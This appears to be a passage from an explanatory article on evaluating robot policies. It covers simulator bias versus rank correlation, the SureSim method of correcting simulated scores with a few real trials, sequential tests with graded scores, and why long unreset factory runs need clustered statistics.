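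Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and a nuclear facility. The policies' scores in these simulated scenes still had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, and the researchers suggest using the method to test policies before sending robots to such places. But nobody ran the policies in a real mine, and the high correlation shows that changing the scenery hardly changed the ranking. That would also happen if the world model did not simulate any of the things that make a mine difficult, such as dust and uneven ground.

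### The right order with the wrong rates

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still give the wrong success rate for every one of them:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% |
| B | 60% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 90% |

Both correlations are exactly 1 in this invented example, because each simulated rate is half the real rate plus 50 points. A laboratory that only wants the best policy will correctly choose C. A warehouse that plans for 1,000 picks a day will expect 100 failures but get 200, and may have too few people to handle them.

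Real simulators show the same kind of error. The line that best fits the results in *ProWorld* is

simulated rate = 0.82 × real rate + 10.53

with both rates in percent. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would score about 19% in simulation, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would score about 84%. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both of the world models tested made tasks easier than they were in reality, although that comparison had only five real trials per policy and task.

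Many researchers do not require a simulation to copy real behaviour exactly. The main goal of *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) is instead a strong correlation between relative performance in simulation and in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports biased scores but strong correlations on four tasks, and concludes that a policy that does substantially better in simulation is likely to do better in reality. A small simulated lead, however, may come from the bias.

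*WorldComposer* has the lowest correlation in the first of these two tables, but it may be the most useful for predicting rates because its simulated rates are close to the real ones.

### Correcting the simulator with a few real trials

If the simulator's error is fairly consistent, researchers can measure it and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim:

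1. Choose the range of situations that matter, such as objects to pick up, and build a simulated version of each.
2. Run the policy in all the simulated situations.
3. Pick some of the situations at random and run the policy there on the real robot too.
4. In each of these pairs, subtract the simulated score from the real one. The average difference is an estimate of the simulator's bias.
5. Add this difference to the average simulated score.
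6. Compute a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in both averages.

If Y is a real score and f a simulated one, with n pairs and N further simulated situations, the simplest version of the estimate is

estimate = (1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (Y − f)

The first sum covers the extra simulations and the second covers the pairs.

In one experiment, the researchers had trained a policy only to put a tomato on a plate, and wanted to know how well it handled other objects. They used 60 real objects with simulated copies and 700 more simulated objects. Each real score was the average of five attempts, with partial credit for grasping the object. The paired scores averaged 0.246 on the robot and 0.188 in simulation, so the simulator was too pessimistic by 0.058. The extra simulations averaged 0.174. The corrected estimate is

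0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232

The researchers' preferred version averages all 760 simulated scores in the first step, which gives 0.233.

To find the interval, the method places an imaginary series of bets against each possible value of the true average. It rejects a value if the bets would have multiplied the stake by ten. The remaining values form a 90% confidence interval. Its average width was 0.160, so an interval centred on the estimate would run from about 0.15 to 0.31. The 60 real scores alone gave a width of 0.187.

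Without simulation, the researchers would have needed about 80 real objects instead of 60 to get an interval as narrow as SureSim's, a saving of 25%. For a version of π0 trained on several objects, the saving was about 20%. The saving is useful but modest, given that researchers must first build the simulator, model the objects and match the cameras.

The gain depends on how well the simulator predicts which individual situations are hard. It disappears if the differences Y − f vary as much as the real scores do. With plenty of simulations, the method helps only when

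correlation > (spread of f) / (2 × spread of Y)

where spread means standard deviation. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, the correlation has to exceed 0.5. It was about 0.7 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for π0.

When the researchers left out the hardest starting position for π0, the correlation dropped to −0.05 and SureSim gave no improvement. The average scores were still close, at 0.983 on the robot and 0.932 in simulation. But the policy now succeeded almost every time, and the simulated scores did not predict its few failures. Subtracting them only added noise, and the variance rose from 0.014 to 0.029. The same problem could arise when testing a policy that is ready for use, since it should also succeed almost every time.

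The correlations in RoboWorld and similar studies do not show whether SureSim would work with those simulators. These studies compare the average results of different policies, while SureSim needs a simulator that predicts how one policy's results vary between situations. A simulator could predict the averages very well but this variation badly.

SureSim's guarantee also assumes that the paired and extra situations come from the same range. Badithela and colleagues had to take the extra objects from a library of 3D models, because no large collection of real objects with matching models exists. In the main π0 experiment, the robot averaged 0.825 in reality and 0.820 in simulation on the paired objects, but 0.772 in simulation on the library objects. The corrected estimate was therefore 0.777. This lower figure may be right for a wider range of objects, but it may also reflect a difference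 between the two collections.

### Stopping early and giving partial credit

Laboratories can also run fewer real trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. This requires a sequential test, which accounts for repeated checks. With an ordinary statistical test, checking after every trial and stopping at the first significant difference gives many chances to mistake luck for a real difference.

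The test in Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Binary Success*, keeps a running measure of the evidence that a new policy is better than an old one. The measure starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the software updates it:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, from 0 to 1, and ξ sets how strongly the test reacts. The software can adjust ξ between 0 and 1 using only earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the evidence has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the laboratory checks it. The laboratory can therefore stop and declare the new policy better once the evidence reaches 20.

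Suppose ξ stays at 0.5. Each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, the evidence grows by half. Eight such results in a row bring it to 25.6, and the test ends. If both policies fail, the evidence doesn't change. With graded scores, though, the evidence would still grow by a fifth if the new policy finished 80% of the job and the old one 40%.

Snyder and colleagues applied several tests to an earlier study that compared two policies on five real tasks, with 50 trials per policy on each task, or 500 in all. The best sequential test for plain successes and failures would have needed 376 trials, 25% fewer. Their own test with graded scores would have needed 286, or 43% fewer. On five simulated tasks, their test reduced the number of trials from 2,000 to 598.

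The savings depend on how many trials the original researchers ran, and would have been smaller if they had run 30 per task. Savings are also small when the policies are of similar quality, and on one of the real tasks no test reached a decision within 50 trials.

Graded scores also measure something slightly different from success rates. On two of the real tasks, cutting an apple and cleaning up litter, the test found a difference in the graded scores, but none of the tests found one in the success rates. The better policy got further with the job, which is encouraging for researchers choosing what to develop next but may be worth nothing to a factory if somebody still has to finish every job by hand.

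### Why long runs need different statistics

These methods assume that one trial does not affect the next. Resets help ensure this in a laboratory, but a robot at work gets no resets. *Physical AI* warns that success in physical trials does not guarantee sustained operation.

*HolidayFactory 1.0* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes seven simulated factory tasks in which the scene is never reset between jobs. If a robot loading a conveyor knocks one box askew, the next five jobs can be spoiled, so failures tend to come in groups. Lee and colleagues therefore treat each whole run, rather than each job, as the unit for statistics.

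A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If each run contains m jobs, and the results of any two jobs in the same run have a correlation of ρ, then

equivalent independent trials = total jobs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If a laboratory records ten runs of 100 jobs each, with a 90% success rate and a correlation of 0.1 between jobs in the same run, the 1,000 jobs give about as much information as 92 independent trials. The 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 if the jobs were treated as independent.

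Making the runs longer barely helps in this example. Ten runs of 1,000 jobs each would be worth 99 independent trials, while the same 10,000 jobs split into 100 runs would be worth 917. Longer runs help more if the effect of each mistake fades, as it does when a worker tidies up every hour. They are also the only way to observe slow changes such as wear. A good test therefore needs several long runs, ideally on different robots. Figure 03's 200 hours of sorting packages count as only one.

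Real trials can depend on each other even with a reset every time. *AutoEval* describes a test of one policy in which the robot made 450 attempts to open a drawer over about 11 hours. Results stayed within about 10% for the first 350 attempts. If a motor gets hot or a camera slips during such a test, it impairs every later attempt, and resetting the drawer does not fix the problem.

Sequential tests have the same weakness, because a group of related failures can look like strong evidence. Researchers could use each run's success rate as one score, but they would then need many runs to reach a decision. Lee and colleagues warn that other corrections for grouped data can be unreliable when there are few runs.

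Their simulator models motor heating and electrical limits, which could make it better suited to long runs than most simulators. They have not yet checked it against a physical robot or used the seven tasks to compare policies, so they do not know how many runs it would take to tell two policies apart.
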